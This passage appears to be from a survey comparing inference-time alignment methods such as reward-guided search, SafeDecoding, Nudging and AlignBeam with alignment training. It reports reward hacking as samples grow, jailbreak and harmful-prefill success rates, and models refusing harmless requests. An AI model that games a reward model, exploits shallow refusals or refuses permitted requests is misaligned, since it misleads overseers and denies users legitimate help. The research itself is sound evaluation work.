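ARGS calls the reward model k times for every token. The earliest method for reducing this computation was to make each call do less work. Deng and Raffel's *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) used a reward model that reads only from left to right, so its results for the existing text can be reused when a token is added. With ten candidates per token and a 128-token answer, the reward model processes 1,280 tokens, compared with about 82,000 if it reread the answer so far for each candidate.

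*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes CARDS, which makes fewer model calls by scoring short segments. The language model generates text until its uncertainty about the next token is high, which often happens where one unit of meaning ends and another begins. The reward model then scores the text so far. If the score reaches a threshold, the system keeps the segment. Below the threshold, the system usually discards the segment and tries again, and the lower the score, the lower the chance of keeping it. Complete segments also suit the reward model better, since it was trained on whole answers and can give inaccurate scores to text that stops mid-phrase.

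On LLaMA-7B, CARDS needed 873 model calls per answer, compared with 2,580 for best-of-20 and 5,248 for ARGS with 40 candidates. It took about 70% less time than either. But the unmodified model needs only 128 calls for a 128-token answer, so CARDS still made almost seven times as many.

The comparison with best-of-20 also favors CARDS. Both methods took about 0.05 seconds per call, which suggests that the 20 answers were generated one after another. Generating them in parallel could take little more time than generating one. CARDS has to accept each segment before starting the next, and Li and colleagues list running it efficiently on batches of requests as an open problem.

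In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) redesigned the reward model. Their method, FaRMA, scores every possible next token in a single call, so considering more candidates doesn't require more calls. They compared it with other methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using a one-billion-parameter language model and a reward model of the same size. A separate reward model graded the results.

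| Method | Calls per summary | Minutes for 100 summaries | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | One per token | 2 | 0.98 |
| ARGS | 657 | 32 | 1.46 |
| CARDS | 338 | 17 | 1.73 |
| FaRMA | 107 | 5 | 2.05 |
| Trained with PPO | One per token | 2 | 2.05 |
| Trained with DPO, a simpler alternative to PPO | One per token | 2 | 2.08 |

ARGS took 16 times as long as the unmodified model here, compared with 1.9 times in its own paper. The size of the reward model probably explains much of the difference, because the reward models that Khanov and colleagues used with OPT had at most 350 million parameters, about an eighth as many as OPT-2.7b.

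FaRMA matched the trained models on reward but took 2.5 times as long to generate text. In a dialogue test, halving the size of the reward model cut this to 1.5 times but also lowered the reward from 1.80 to 1.41, compared with 1.92 for PPO. *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, a University of Waterloo thesis that covers FaRMA, describes the overhead of its efficient algorithm as "minor". That seems fair compared with ARGS, but a 50% increase in generation time would matter to a company serving millions of requests.

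FaRMA also changes how the reward model scores an unfinished answer. Some earlier methods score an opening by the average reward of its likely endings. Suppose one opening leads equally often to an answer worth 6 and one worth −6, while another always leads to an answer worth 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so the search takes the second opening and can't reach the answer worth 6. FaRMA scores each opening by its best ending, which is 6 for the first and 4 for the second. This works only if the reward model later scores the good ending above the bad one. If it wrongly gives a bad ending a very high score, the search will favour openings that lead to it.

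### What a frozen model almost never says

Cheaper search doesn't help if the model hardly ever produces the right answer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much this limits any method that has only a frozen model and an imperfect reward model. (They are a different team from the Huang and colleagues who wrote *Safety Tax*.)

Their central quantity is coverage, which describes how much probability the model already gives to good answers. Write π for the frozen model's probabilities and π* for those of an ideal model that one would like to match. For a prompt x, the coverage coefficient is

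C(x) = average of π*(y | x) / π(y | x), over answers y drawn from π*

A high coefficient means poor coverage. If the ideal model always gives one particular answer and the frozen model gives that answer 1% of the time, the coefficient is 1/0.01 = 100.

The other ingredient is the reward model's squared error, ε². This is the average squared gap between its score and the true reward, taken over answers that the frozen model writes. Regret is the ideal model's average true reward minus the method's. Huang and colleagues proved that for any method, and any coefficient of 16 or more that the model allows, there is a case in which

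regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²)

With a coefficient of 100 and a squared error of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, the bound is ¼ × √1 = 0.25. That is a quarter of the scale if rewards run from 0 to 1. With the same coefficient and a typical error of 0.01, the bound would be 0.025. The bound describes the worst case, so a method may do much better on a particular task.

A reward model can be accurate on average and still be useless on rare answers. An answer that the model gives 1% of the time has only 1% of the weight in the average error. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the reward model could be wrong about that answer by the full range and add only 0.01 × 1² = 0.01 to the mean squared error. A low average error therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward model will score a rare, excellent answer highly.

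The search usually fails to find even rarer answers, however good the reward model is. Best-of-N can only return something the model has written, and an answer with a one-in-a-million probability would take about three million samples to find. ARGS can make an unlikely answer more likely by adjusting every token, but it considers only the top k tokens at each step. With k = 10, it cannot produce an answer that needs a token outside the top ten, however heavily it weights the reward.

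A training method that learns only from the frozen model's samples and the same reward model also faces this limit. Training can do better by adding information, such as answers written by people or new ratings of the updated model's answers.

### Why more samples can make answers worse

If the judge were perfect, more samples would never hurt. With a real reward model, Huang and colleagues bounded the regret of best-of-N, up to a constant factor, by

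R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

where R is the top of the reward scale. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a good answer becomes more likely to be among the samples. The second term grows, because an answer that the reward model badly overrates also becomes more likely to be among them, and a single one is enough to win. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation, or reward hacking.

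Setting R to 1 and leaving out the constants and the logarithm shows roughly how the sum changes with N. With a coefficient of 10 and a typical error of 0.01, the sum is 1.03 for 10 samples, 0.20 for 100, 0.33 for 1,000 and 1.00 for 10,000. The best N in this example is in the low hundreds, but in practice it depends on quantities that nobody knows for a given prompt. Huang and colleagues also proved a lower bound showing that the second term is real, so the decline is not just a result of loose mathematics.

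They tested this on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems with checkable answers. For each problem they generated 20,000 answers and drew samples from them. With OASST, the smallest of four reward models, accuracy rose at first and then fell as N grew, while the reward of the chosen answers kept rising. The table shows the change in accuracy for the small model Phi-3-Mini, compared with taking a single answer. The last column shows results for Huang and colleagues' alternative to best-of-N.

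| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the two larger reward models, best-of-N noticeably improved the model's mathematics performance even at 8,192 samples. Sampling can therefore improve capabilities rather than reduce them, as long as the reward model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

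### InferenceTimePessimism

InferenceTimePessimism prevents one overrated answer from winning automatically. It works in three steps:

1. The model writes N answers, and the reward model scores them.
2. Each answer gets a weight of max(0, (r − λ)/β), where r is its reward. The developer sets β, and the algorithm then finds the cut-off λ that makes the average weight 1.
3. The algorithm goes through the answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, returning the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more sample.

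Suppose four answers have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and β is 0.2. The cut-off is then 0.33, and the answers' chances of selection are 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. Best-of-N would always choose the last answer. The larger β is, the more evenly these chances are spread.

For a fixed β, the guarantee on regret doesn't get worse as N grows. With the right β, regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, which best-of-N cannot always do even with the best N. On GSM8K, the algorithm avoided the collapse with OASST and made no clear difference with the two strongest reward models. The comparison somewhat favored the algorithm, because Huang and colleagues used the best β they found but fixed best-of-N at 8,192 samples. A well-chosen smaller N would have avoided part of the drop.

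The algorithm can choose only from answers the model writes, and it cannot correct the reward model. The ideal β also depends on the coverage and the error, which are usually unknown. With OASST, caution brought accuracy back to about its starting level, so the extra computation barely improved it.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reopen the question of whether best-of-N is suboptimal. They argue that average true reward may mean little in many practical settings, and instead use the win rate, which is how often one answer beats another in a direct comparison. Earlier approaches are provably suboptimal by that measure, so which method is optimal depends on how performance is measured. Best-of-N is still vulnerable to reward hacking, but a simple variant provably prevents it without losing statistical performance.

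Another approach is to combine several reward models so that the choice depends less on any one of them. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) does this and calibrates the weight given to each, which reduced reward hacking on visual question answering and mathematical reasoning while preserving alignment performance. Each added reward model also has to score the answers, which takes more computation.

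### Setting the balance between helpfulness and harm

A single reward score hides the trade-off that causes much of the alignment tax. If one model scores helpfulness and another scores harm, someone has to decide how many points of one are worth a point of the other. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* replaces this guess with a calculation called LARA. The developer sets a limit τ on average harm, and LARA looks for the most helpful behaviour within that limit that doesn't stray too far from the original model. The solution is to score each answer by

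helpfulness − λ · harm

where λ is the price of harm. Suppose one answer scores 3 for helpfulness and 4 for harm, and another scores 2 and 1. With λ at zero the first wins, and with λ at 0.6 the second wins by 1.4 to 0.6.

Average harm never rises as λ increases, so a simple binary search finds the lowest price that meets the limit. Calibration used 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. For the model Llama-3.2-3B with best-of-20, it gave these prices (lower harm scores are safer):

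| Limit on average harm | Price of harm, λ | Average harm achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.0 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.0 | No price works | – |

The last two rows look like a coverage problem. The tradeoff gets much steeper as the limit nears the safety level of the safest answers the model tends to give, and beyond that point no weighting can help. A developer who needs the stricter limit has to change the model or refuse more requests.

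On 1,024 test prompts, best-of-20 with LARA balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other inference-time methods, but a model trained with Safe-RLHF, which imposes the same kind of limit during training, did better. ARGS and the other token-level methods gave less helpful answers than the model they started from. Separate models scored helpfulness and harm for these results. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, changing λ made little difference to best-of-20. The paper explains that GPT's two ratings largely measured the same thing, with a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is plausible, but it means the evidence that the calibration helps comes from only one kind of judge.

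LARA also limits only the average across answers, so many very safe answers can offset a few dangerous ones. This makes it a poor fit for risks where a single answer matters.

### When search finds the filter's mistakes

A stricter design first removes every answer that a safety classifier rejects and then picks the most helpful of the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, showed that this can become less safe as the number of samples grows. The classifier will miss some unsafe answers, and a reward model that favours detailed, compliant answers may score them above the safe ones, many of which are refusals. If 1% of answers are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, the system will return an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% with 500.

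In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, a reward model selected among them, and a separate classifier judged how many of the selected answers were unsafe. With the reward model Beaver, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. With Skywork, it fell to 6.8%. The answers and the filter were identical, so the whole difference came from how the two reward models ranked the answers.

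Wachi and colleagues also tried a version of pessimistic sampling on the filtered answers. With Beaver, it kept the unsafe share closer to its starting level, but with Skywork, 8.7% of answers were unsafe, more than with plain best-of-N. Pessimism limits how far selection can magnify the filter's errors, but also how far a good reward model can correct them.

### Whether anyone measured accuracy

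Few of the experiments test the usual argument for these methods, that a frozen model keeps its abilities. Khanov and colleagues judged ARGS by reward, variety of wording, relevance to the prompt and GPT-4's preferences. Rashid and colleagues judged FaRMA by reward, GPT-4's preferences and how much repeated answers differed. LARA's tests cover helpfulness and harm. None of these would show whether the model had become worse at algebra or at getting dates right.

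Li and colleagues come closer by using AlpacaEval, which compares general chat quality against GPT-4's. But under every method, LLaMA-7B won fewer than 2% of the length-adjusted comparisons, which leaves little room to detect a loss. Li and colleagues also found high variety within each CARDS answer, while Rashid and colleagues found little variety between answers. Ten CARDS answers to the same dialogue prompt had an average overlap score of 0.86, compared with 0.29 for the unmodified model and 0.42 for PPO, so someone who asked for a second attempt would get nearly the same text.

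Huang and colleagues measured accuracy, but they used the reward model to find correct answers. The missing experiment would guide a model towards harmless answers and then test it on mathematics. It would also count refusals of harmless requests, since a harm score that is sensitive to alarming words could favour a refusal whenever one appears among the samples.

### Entries under the seven headings

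| Heading | Selection with a reward model, compared with alignment training |
|---|---|
| Capability | Unknown when selecting for harmlessness. When selecting for correct answers, maths accuracy changed by −5.6% to +13.1% from the unmodified model's, depending on the reward model. |
| Overhead and latency | Much higher: N times the generation for best-of-N, with nothing to read until every answer is finished. FaRMA took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long as a trained model, and ARGS up to 16 times. |
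| Over-refusal | Unknown. Setting the price of harm too high makes answers less helpful. |
| Scope | Narrower: limited to answers that the frozen model already gives reasonably often. |
| Jailbreak resistance | Similar to training in one test, where both did little: LLaMA-7B fulfilled 100% of harmful requests unguided, 93% with CARDS and 95% after PPO. More samples can make a filtered system more or less safe. |
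| Brittleness | Probably higher: results depend on the reward model, the number of samples and the weight on the reward. |
| Set-up cost | Usually lower: a reward model, plus a harm model and 40,000 sampled answers for LARA, but no training of the main model. |

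## Mixing in the predictions of a small aligned model

Reward-guided search can only select text that the large model was already fairly likely to generate. Several other methods use a small aligned model to influence the large model's output during generation, which can introduce words the large model was unlikely to produce. These methods are meant to combine the small model's good behaviour with the large model's knowledge, without having to align the large model.

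To see how the methods differ, suppose a user makes a harmful request. The large model has a 0.6 probability of beginning its answer with "Sure" and a 0.1 probability of beginning with "I" (as in "I cannot"). For the small aligned model, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8.

### Proxy tuning, SafeDecoding and Nudging

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, use two small models, one aligned and one not. (They are a different team from the Liu and colleagues who built PICA.) Proxy tuning adds the difference between the two to the large model's logits:

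logit = large model + small aligned model − small unaligned model

Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, and subtracting them amounts to dividing. Suppose the large model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "I" 0.1, the small aligned model gives them 0.1 and 0.8, and the small unaligned model gives them 0.5 and 0.1. Then "Sure" ends up with a weight of 0.6 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.12 and "I" with 0.1 × 0.8/0.1 = 0.8, so the answer will probably open with a refusal.

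Proxy tuning, which here steered the base model Llama-2-70B with two 7-billion-parameter models, closed 88% of the gap to Meta's own tuned 70B model, averaged over five measures. In mathematics it closed only about half the gap, raising accuracy on GSM8K from 9.6% to 32.0%, while the tuned model scored 51.8%. On questions about common misconceptions, the proxy-tuned model answered truthfully 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the tuned model. Liu and colleagues suggest that steering during decoding may preserve knowledge better than training does. The truthfulness result fits that idea, but a developer who chose proxy tuning would lose a lot of accuracy in mathematics.

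All three models have to process every token. Generation took about 2.4 times as long as with a tuned 13B model and 1.5 times as long as with a tuned 70B one. Running the three models in parallel removed most of the delay but used three GPUs instead of one.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, need only one helper, an "expert" made by fine-tuning a copy of the original model on at most 72 refusals. This takes less than a minute. For the first two tokens of an answer, the system considers tokens that both versions rank highly, and scores each one as

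score = p(original) + α · [p(expert) − p(original)]

Setting α to 1 would give the expert's probabilities. Xu and colleagues set it to 3, which triples the expert's shift away from the original model's probabilities. If the expert had the same probabilities as the small model in the example, "Sure" would score −0.9 and "I" would score 2.2. After the first two tokens, the original model generates the rest of the response alone.

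On Vicuna-7B, a model with weak safety training, six kinds of jailbreak succeeded 40% to 100% of the time without SafeDecoding and at most 9% of the time with it. Generating each token took 7% longer on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama-2-7B-chat. The MT-Bench score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 on Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 on Llama-2. The expert alone scored 3.46 because it refuses many harmless requests, so using it for only two tokens avoids most of the loss in score. But MT-Bench is a poor test of wrongful refusals. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2-7B-chat with SafeDecoding refused more than half of the harmless questions.

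Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, leave the probabilities alone and swap the writer instead:

next word = the small model's choice if the base model's highest token probability is below γ, and the base model's own choice otherwise

Fei and colleagues set γ to 0.3 or 0.4. In the running example, the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6, which is above the threshold, so Nudging would not step in. The method relies on base models being uncertain wherever alignment would change their answer, which is often true. In the paper's analysis, a threshold of 0.5 caught over 80% of the positions where the base model gave a low rank to the aligned model's choice of token, although only 11% of all positions fell below it. But Nudging would not correct a model that has learned from fine-tuning to comply confidently.

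Llama-2-70B averaged 57.9% across 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge when a 7B chat model nudged it, against 56.7% for the tuned 70B model. Gemma-2-27B reached 70.3% with Nudging and 74.4% with tuning. Nudging also beat URIAL's three-example prompt by 10 to 25 points on these tests, but the two did about equally well on open-ended requests. URIAL's prompt made OLMo-7B refuse harmless questions and score zero on at least one test, though such over-refusal is rarely seen in a prompted base model.

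Fei and colleagues report that Nudging took 286 seconds on 100 maths problems and proxy tuning took 5,330, or 18.6 times as long. Both ran through API calls without caching, which especially slows proxy tuning because it runs three models for every token. With caching, nudging Llama-2-70B takes about 15% longer than running the base model alone, and proxy tuning at that size took about 50% longer than a tuned model in Liu and colleagues' measurements. The two papers used different hardware, but with caching, proxy tuning probably takes closer to 1.3 times as long as Nudging than 19 times.

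### Why the first tokens matter so much

SafeDecoding changes only two tokens in an answer that may be hundreds of tokens long. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why this can work. It tested base models that were forced to begin their answers with a refusal phrase. Without a forced opening, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. With one, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on which of five refusal phrases was used. Text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, and a base model has already learned this from its training text.

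Alignment training seems to take the same shortcut. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and its predictions differed from the base model's mainly in the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues point out that RLHF scores answers the model has written. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so it gets little training in recovering from one. When they supplied the beginning of a harmful answer and made it longer, the rate at which aligned models produced harmful answers rose from almost zero to more than half.

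A small aligned model can therefore provide most of its protection against direct harmful requests within a few tokens. That protection fails if the answer starts out harmless and becomes harmful later, or if something gets the model past its refusal.

Training can affect more of the answer than its first few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that, at positions 20 to 100, a staged form of safety training suppresses harmful tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form. Inference-time methods may be able to affect later tokens too. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations separate harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer, if the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn are re-inserted. Methods that mix predictions only for the first few tokens don't use this information.

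### How AlignBeam works

Proxy tuning and SafeDecoding require models that share a vocabulary. This is awkward for specialised models, which often lose their safety training when fine-tuned on medical or financial text and may have no small aligned model in the same family. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) designed AlignBeam for such cases. They use Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the small aligned model in nearly all their experiments.

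1. **Translation.** Both models read the request and predict the next token. The system takes the small model's 50 likeliest tokens, turns each into text and looks that text up in the large model's vocabulary. When the models come from different families, about 12% of these tokens have no single-token equivalent, and the default version drops them.
2. **Mixing.** Each remaining token scores α · p(small) + (1 − α) · p(large), with α at 0.5. In the running example, "Sure" gets 0.35 and "I" gets 0.45. Tokens outside the small model's top 50 get nothing, so the small model restricts the opening even when α is low.
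3. **Branching.** The system keeps the K highest-scoring tokens as separate openings and extends each by mixing until it has N tokens. The defaults are K = 3 and N = 6.
4. **Finishing and judging.** The large model completes all three answers alone. A judge, also Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, rates each one's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the user receives the safest.

A sweep over N on Llama-3.1-8B confirms how much the opening matters. The unmodified model refused 17.5% of requests on AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests. Mixing the first three tokens raised this to 92.7%, and mixing the first twenty raised it only to 97.3%. Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, rose from 11.0% to 22.7% with three tokens and to 32.4% with twenty.

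### Direct requests and disguised ones

Across five pairs of models, AlignBeam raised the average refusal rate on AdvBench from 38.1% to 91.5%. On WildJailbreak, where several sentences of framing surround a harmful request, the average rose only from 19.5% to 21.0%.

These figures count an answer as a refusal if it contains certain phrases. A classifier that judges whether the answer is harmful gives a smaller gain on AdvBench, from 66.5% safe to 97.2%. Chawla and colleagues call the phrase-based gain a lower bound on the true one, because base models often write gibberish that the classifier counts as safe. But gibberish is harmless, so the classifier's 31-point gain is the better estimate of how much harm AlignBeam prevents.

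The classifier's figures also allow a comparison with alignment training, which is the one that matters for the alignment tax. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each version of Llama-3.1-8B handled safely.

| Test | Base model | Base model with AlignBeam | Meta's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 52.5% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| HarmBench, standard requests | 49.1% | 91.6% | 95.2% |
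| HarmBench, requests with context | 53.2% | 80.7% | 98.4% |
| Sorry-Bench | 34.9% | 74.3% | 83.6% |
| WildJailbreak | 21.5% | 30.1% | 62.2% |

On direct requests, AlignBeam works nearly as well as training, but on disguised ones it closes only about a fifth of the gap. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to mixing predictions only for the first six tokens, since a disguised request can lead to harm well after that.

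That is probably part of the reason, but the small model may also fail to recognise disguised requests as harmful, in which case mixing in its predictions would not produce a refusal. Two of the paper's other results support this explanation. A maths model with twenty mixed tokens gained only 3.5 points on WildJailbreak. Adding AlignBeam to Meta's tuned model lowered the share of WildJailbreak requests that the model handled safely from 62.2% to 52.0%. The small model's predictions seem to have overridden some of the better-aligned model's refusals. If the small model does miss disguised requests, mixing for longer would not help much, and a developer would need a small model that is better at recognising them.

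### Saying sorry, then answering

After the opening, the large model generates text alone, and it may apologise and then provide what the user asked for. Xu and colleagues saw this in 31 of 250 SafeDecoding answers. With AlignBeam, it was most common in DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, whose training did little to teach it what should follow "I cannot help with that". That model therefore needed twenty mixed tokens, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

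Phrase matching scores such an answer as a success. AlignBeam's main measure counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any of 22 phrases, including "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". Full instructions therefore count as a refusal if they follow an apology or come with a warning that the activity is illegal. SafeDecoding's attack success rates have the same weakness. Against one attack on Guanaco-7B, SafeDecoding cut the success rate measured by phrase matching from 100% to 2%, but GPT-4's average rating of the harm, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), fell only from 4.34 to 2.54.

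Phrase matching can also undercount refusals. When Chawla and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the small model, phrase matching found refusals in only 7.1% of AdvBench answers, while the classifier judged 99.6% safe. The counts differ because this model's refusals don't use the phrases being matched.

AlignBeam has a partial fix. If an opening matches a refusal phrase, the large model may add only N + 20 more tokens, which leaves little room for instructions. The same rule could cut short a good answer from a medical model if it began with "I'm sorry to hear that".

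### Refusing harmless requests

With AlignBeam's default settings, Llama-3.1-8B refused 22.3% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, up from 11.0%. On another harmless set, JBB-Benign, refusals rose from 10% to 26%. The 70-billion-parameter version had a larger increase on OR-Bench-Hard, from 8.2% to 30.2%. Phrase matching may overstate all these refusal rates, since a helpful answer to an alarming-looking question will often contain the word "illegal".

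A third figure doesn't measure over-refusal, though it looks much worse. Chawla and colleagues report that refusals rose from 5.6% to 40.0% across all 450 XSTest prompts. Only 250 of these are safe, as Röttger, Kirk and colleagues explain in *XSTest* (2023), and the other 200 are unsafe prompts that a model should normally refuse.

A 40.0% refusal rate on XSTest's 450 prompts means 180 refusals. All 180 could be correct refusals of unsafe prompts, or all could be wrongful, which would be 72% of the safe prompts. If the model refused unsafe prompts at the 61% rate it showed on Sorry-Bench, about 57 of the refusals would be of safe prompts, or 23% of them. That is close to the OR-Bench-Hard result. The XSTest rate also isn't very stable, since a separate run with the same main settings gave 24.4%.

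### Accuracy, measured in another mode

AlignBeam reports safety figures for the version with three openings and a judge, but accuracy figures for a version that uses less compute, with a single opening, no judge and a permissive prompt for the small model. With the the latter version, DeepSeek-Math's score on GSM8K fell from 77.0% to 76.6%, and a medical model's score on MedQA's exam questions fell from 13.1% to 12.7%.

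The GSM8K result is reassuring as far as it goes. A drop of 0.4 points is about five questions out of 1,319, well within chance. The MedQA result is nearly worthless. Guessing on a multiple-choice test with four or five options would score 20% to 25%, so a model that starts at 13.1% has little accuracy to lose. (The paper also describes the same test as free-form answers scored by their overlap with a doctor's reply, which makes the figure harder still to interpret.)

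Neither result shows how the settings that produced the 91.5% refusal rate affect accuracy. A deployed system could not switch between the modes without first knowing which requests were harmful, and a system that could reliably tell would have little need for AlignBeam.

### Slowdowns and simpler rivals

The next table combines the paper's results for Llama-3.1-8B with its speed comparison. The hard prefix forces the answer to start with a refusal phrase. Llama Guard is Meta's safety classifier. RAIN has a model evaluate its own partial answers and rewind when they look harmful. Top-k contrastive decoding is related to proxy tuning. The two proxy-like methods ran on a different model of about the same size.

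| Method | Refusals, HarmBench | Refusals, AdvBench | Refusals of harmless requests, OR-Bench-Hard | Time, as a multiple of the unmodified model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified base model | 15.0% | 17.5% | 11.0% | 1 |
| Safety prompt | 10.2% | 15.6% | 14.7% | – |
| AlignBeam, K = 1 | – | – | – | about 2 |
| Hard prefix | 82.0% | 97.7% | 23.7% | 2.4–3.2 |
| RAIN | – | – | – | 3.78–4.36 |
| Llama Guard on the answer | 98.2% | 99.4% | 34.6% | 3.9–5.5 |
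| Llama Guard on the prompt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 34.5% | 4.1–6.0 |
| AlignBeam, K = 3 | 79.6% | 94.4% | 22.3% | 4.6–6.6 |
| Top-k contrastive decoding | – | – | – | 4.8–5.4 |
| Proxy tuning | – | – | – | 4.9–5.4 |

The table is a fair guide to how slow AlignBeam is, but not to how slow the other methods are. Chawla and colleagues conclude that AlignBeam is about as slow as its rivals, but they ran Llama Guard, proxy tuning and contrastive decoding inside their own three-answer set-up, which none of these methods needs. Proxy tuning took 1.5 to 2.4 times as long in its own paper. A filter on the prompt ought to save time on harmful requests, because it can refuse before the model writes anything, and here it refused at least 98% of them. Even the hard prefix, a fixed phrase of a few words, supposedly more than doubles the time. RAIN's range comes from its own paper, which used different models.

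AlignBeam's own figure may understate the slowdown in ordinary use, because the requests used for timing were all harmful and refusals are short. In the sweep over N, the slowdown was 5.7 times when the small model influenced only the first token and most answers weren't refusals. It fell to 4.8 times with three mixed tokens and far more refusals.

The hard prefix also refused more harmful requests than AlignBeam, though its over-refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard was 1.4 points higher. This weakens the case for AlignBeam, which is the more elaborate method. But it is unclear how a forced refusal could leave three quarters of harmless requests answered, so the prefix's figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

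The safety prompt made the base model slightly worse, and Chawla and colleagues conclude that system prompts don't reliably fix the problem. That seems right for a bare instruction to a base model. But in Ponce and Etchegoyhen's tests, URIAL's examples made the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, nearly as safe as its tuned version. The examples also take little compute to run, so Chawla and colleagues should have included them in the comparison.

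Instructions work better on models that have had some tuning. Xu and colleagues found that a reminder to be responsible cut one attack's success rate on Vicuna from 100% to 42%. The reminder added 1% to the running time but did nothing against another attack. Safety prompts can also make models refuse safe requests. Röttger and colleagues found that one raised the tuned Mistral-7B's rate of full or partial refusals of such requests from 1.6% to 18.8%.

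### What the small model passes on, and who trained it

The large model takes on the small model's refusal behaviour, including its mistakes. Refusals of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard stayed between 17.8% and 20.2% as α varied from 0.10 to 0.75, but changing the small model had a much larger effect. When Chawla and colleagues guided Qwen2.5-7B-Base with an aligned model of 7 billion parameters, it refused 94.6% of HarmBench requests and 41.1% of those in OR-Bench-Hard. With an aligned model of 0.5 billion parameters, it refused fewer harmful requests (70.7%) and more harmless ones (62.8%). Using a very small aligned model therefore saves computation but makes refusals less accurate.

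Some of these behaviors may predate alignment. Replacing the aligned 3B model with its base version cut AdvBench refusals on Llama-3.1-8B from 94.4% to 69.4%, but raised over-refusal slightly, from 22.3% to 25.4%. Qwen's base models already refuse often; Qwen3-8B-Base alone refused 91.9% of AdvBench requests.

AlignBeam and Nudging are "training-free" only for whoever deploys them. Alibaba trained the Qwen models and Meta trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, so both companies incurred what Leike calls the development tax. Sharing a small aligned model still saves compute, because one can serve many large models. Fei and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning stage alone took 11,776 GPU-hours for Tulu 3 405B, a large open model.

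The arrangement works less well for a developer who disagrees with the small model's policy. A hospital that wants its model to discuss overdoses frankly would have to find or train a different small model and keep it in memory. A 3B model adds more than a third to the weights of an 8B model, but only about 4% to those of a 70B model.

### Entries under the seven headings

| Heading | Mixing in a small aligned model, compared with alignment training |
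|---|---|
| Capability | Mixed. Proxy tuning scored 32.0% on GSM8K against 51.8% for the tuned model, but answered more truthfully. Nudging came within about 4 points of tuned models on average and sometimes beat them. Unknown for AlignBeam with its safety settings. |
| Overhead and latency | Higher: 3–7% for SafeDecoding, about 15% for Nudging, 1.5 to 2.4 times the time for proxy tuning and 2 to 6.6 times for AlignBeam. |
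| Over-refusal | Higher than in the unmodified model: 11.0% to 22.3% with AlignBeam, 5.1% to 54.4% with SafeDecoding. Few direct comparisons with training. |
| Scope | Narrower: strongest on direct requests, where the first tokens settle the matter. AlignBeam's tests cover only single-turn requests in English. |
| Jailbreak resistance | Good for SafeDecoding against six known attacks on Vicuna. Much weaker than training for AlignBeam on disguised requests, with 30.1% handled safely against 62.2%. Chawla and colleagues tried no attacks designed to defeat it. |
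| Brittleness | Higher: results depend heavily on which small model helps, and some large models need a longer mixed opening. |
| Set-up cost | Much lower for the deployer: no training, or about a minute for SafeDecoding's expert. Proxy tuning, Nudging and AlignBeam rely on a small model that someone else paid to align. |

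## Steering internal activations: the effect on accuracy and speed

Activation steering changes the numbers a model computes before choosing its next token, so it needs no extra samples or second language model. Pan and colleagues' survey, in which steering appeared to have almost no drawbacks, did not measure speed or accuracy on ordinary tasks, but other researchers have measured both. Steering usually adds very little time. At the strengths used in researchers' main tests, its effect on MMLU ranged from almost none to a loss of 16 points, depending largely on how well the method avoided affecting harmless text. Much stronger steering can lower the model's accuracy to the level of guessing.

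### How to make a steering vector

1. A developer collects pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question.
2. The model reads each text, and the developer records its activations at a chosen layer. For each token these are a list of several thousand numbers.
3. The developer subtracts the activations for the bad text from those for the good one and averages the differences over all pairs.
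4. While the model is answering a user, the system adds a multiple of this average to the activations at that layer.

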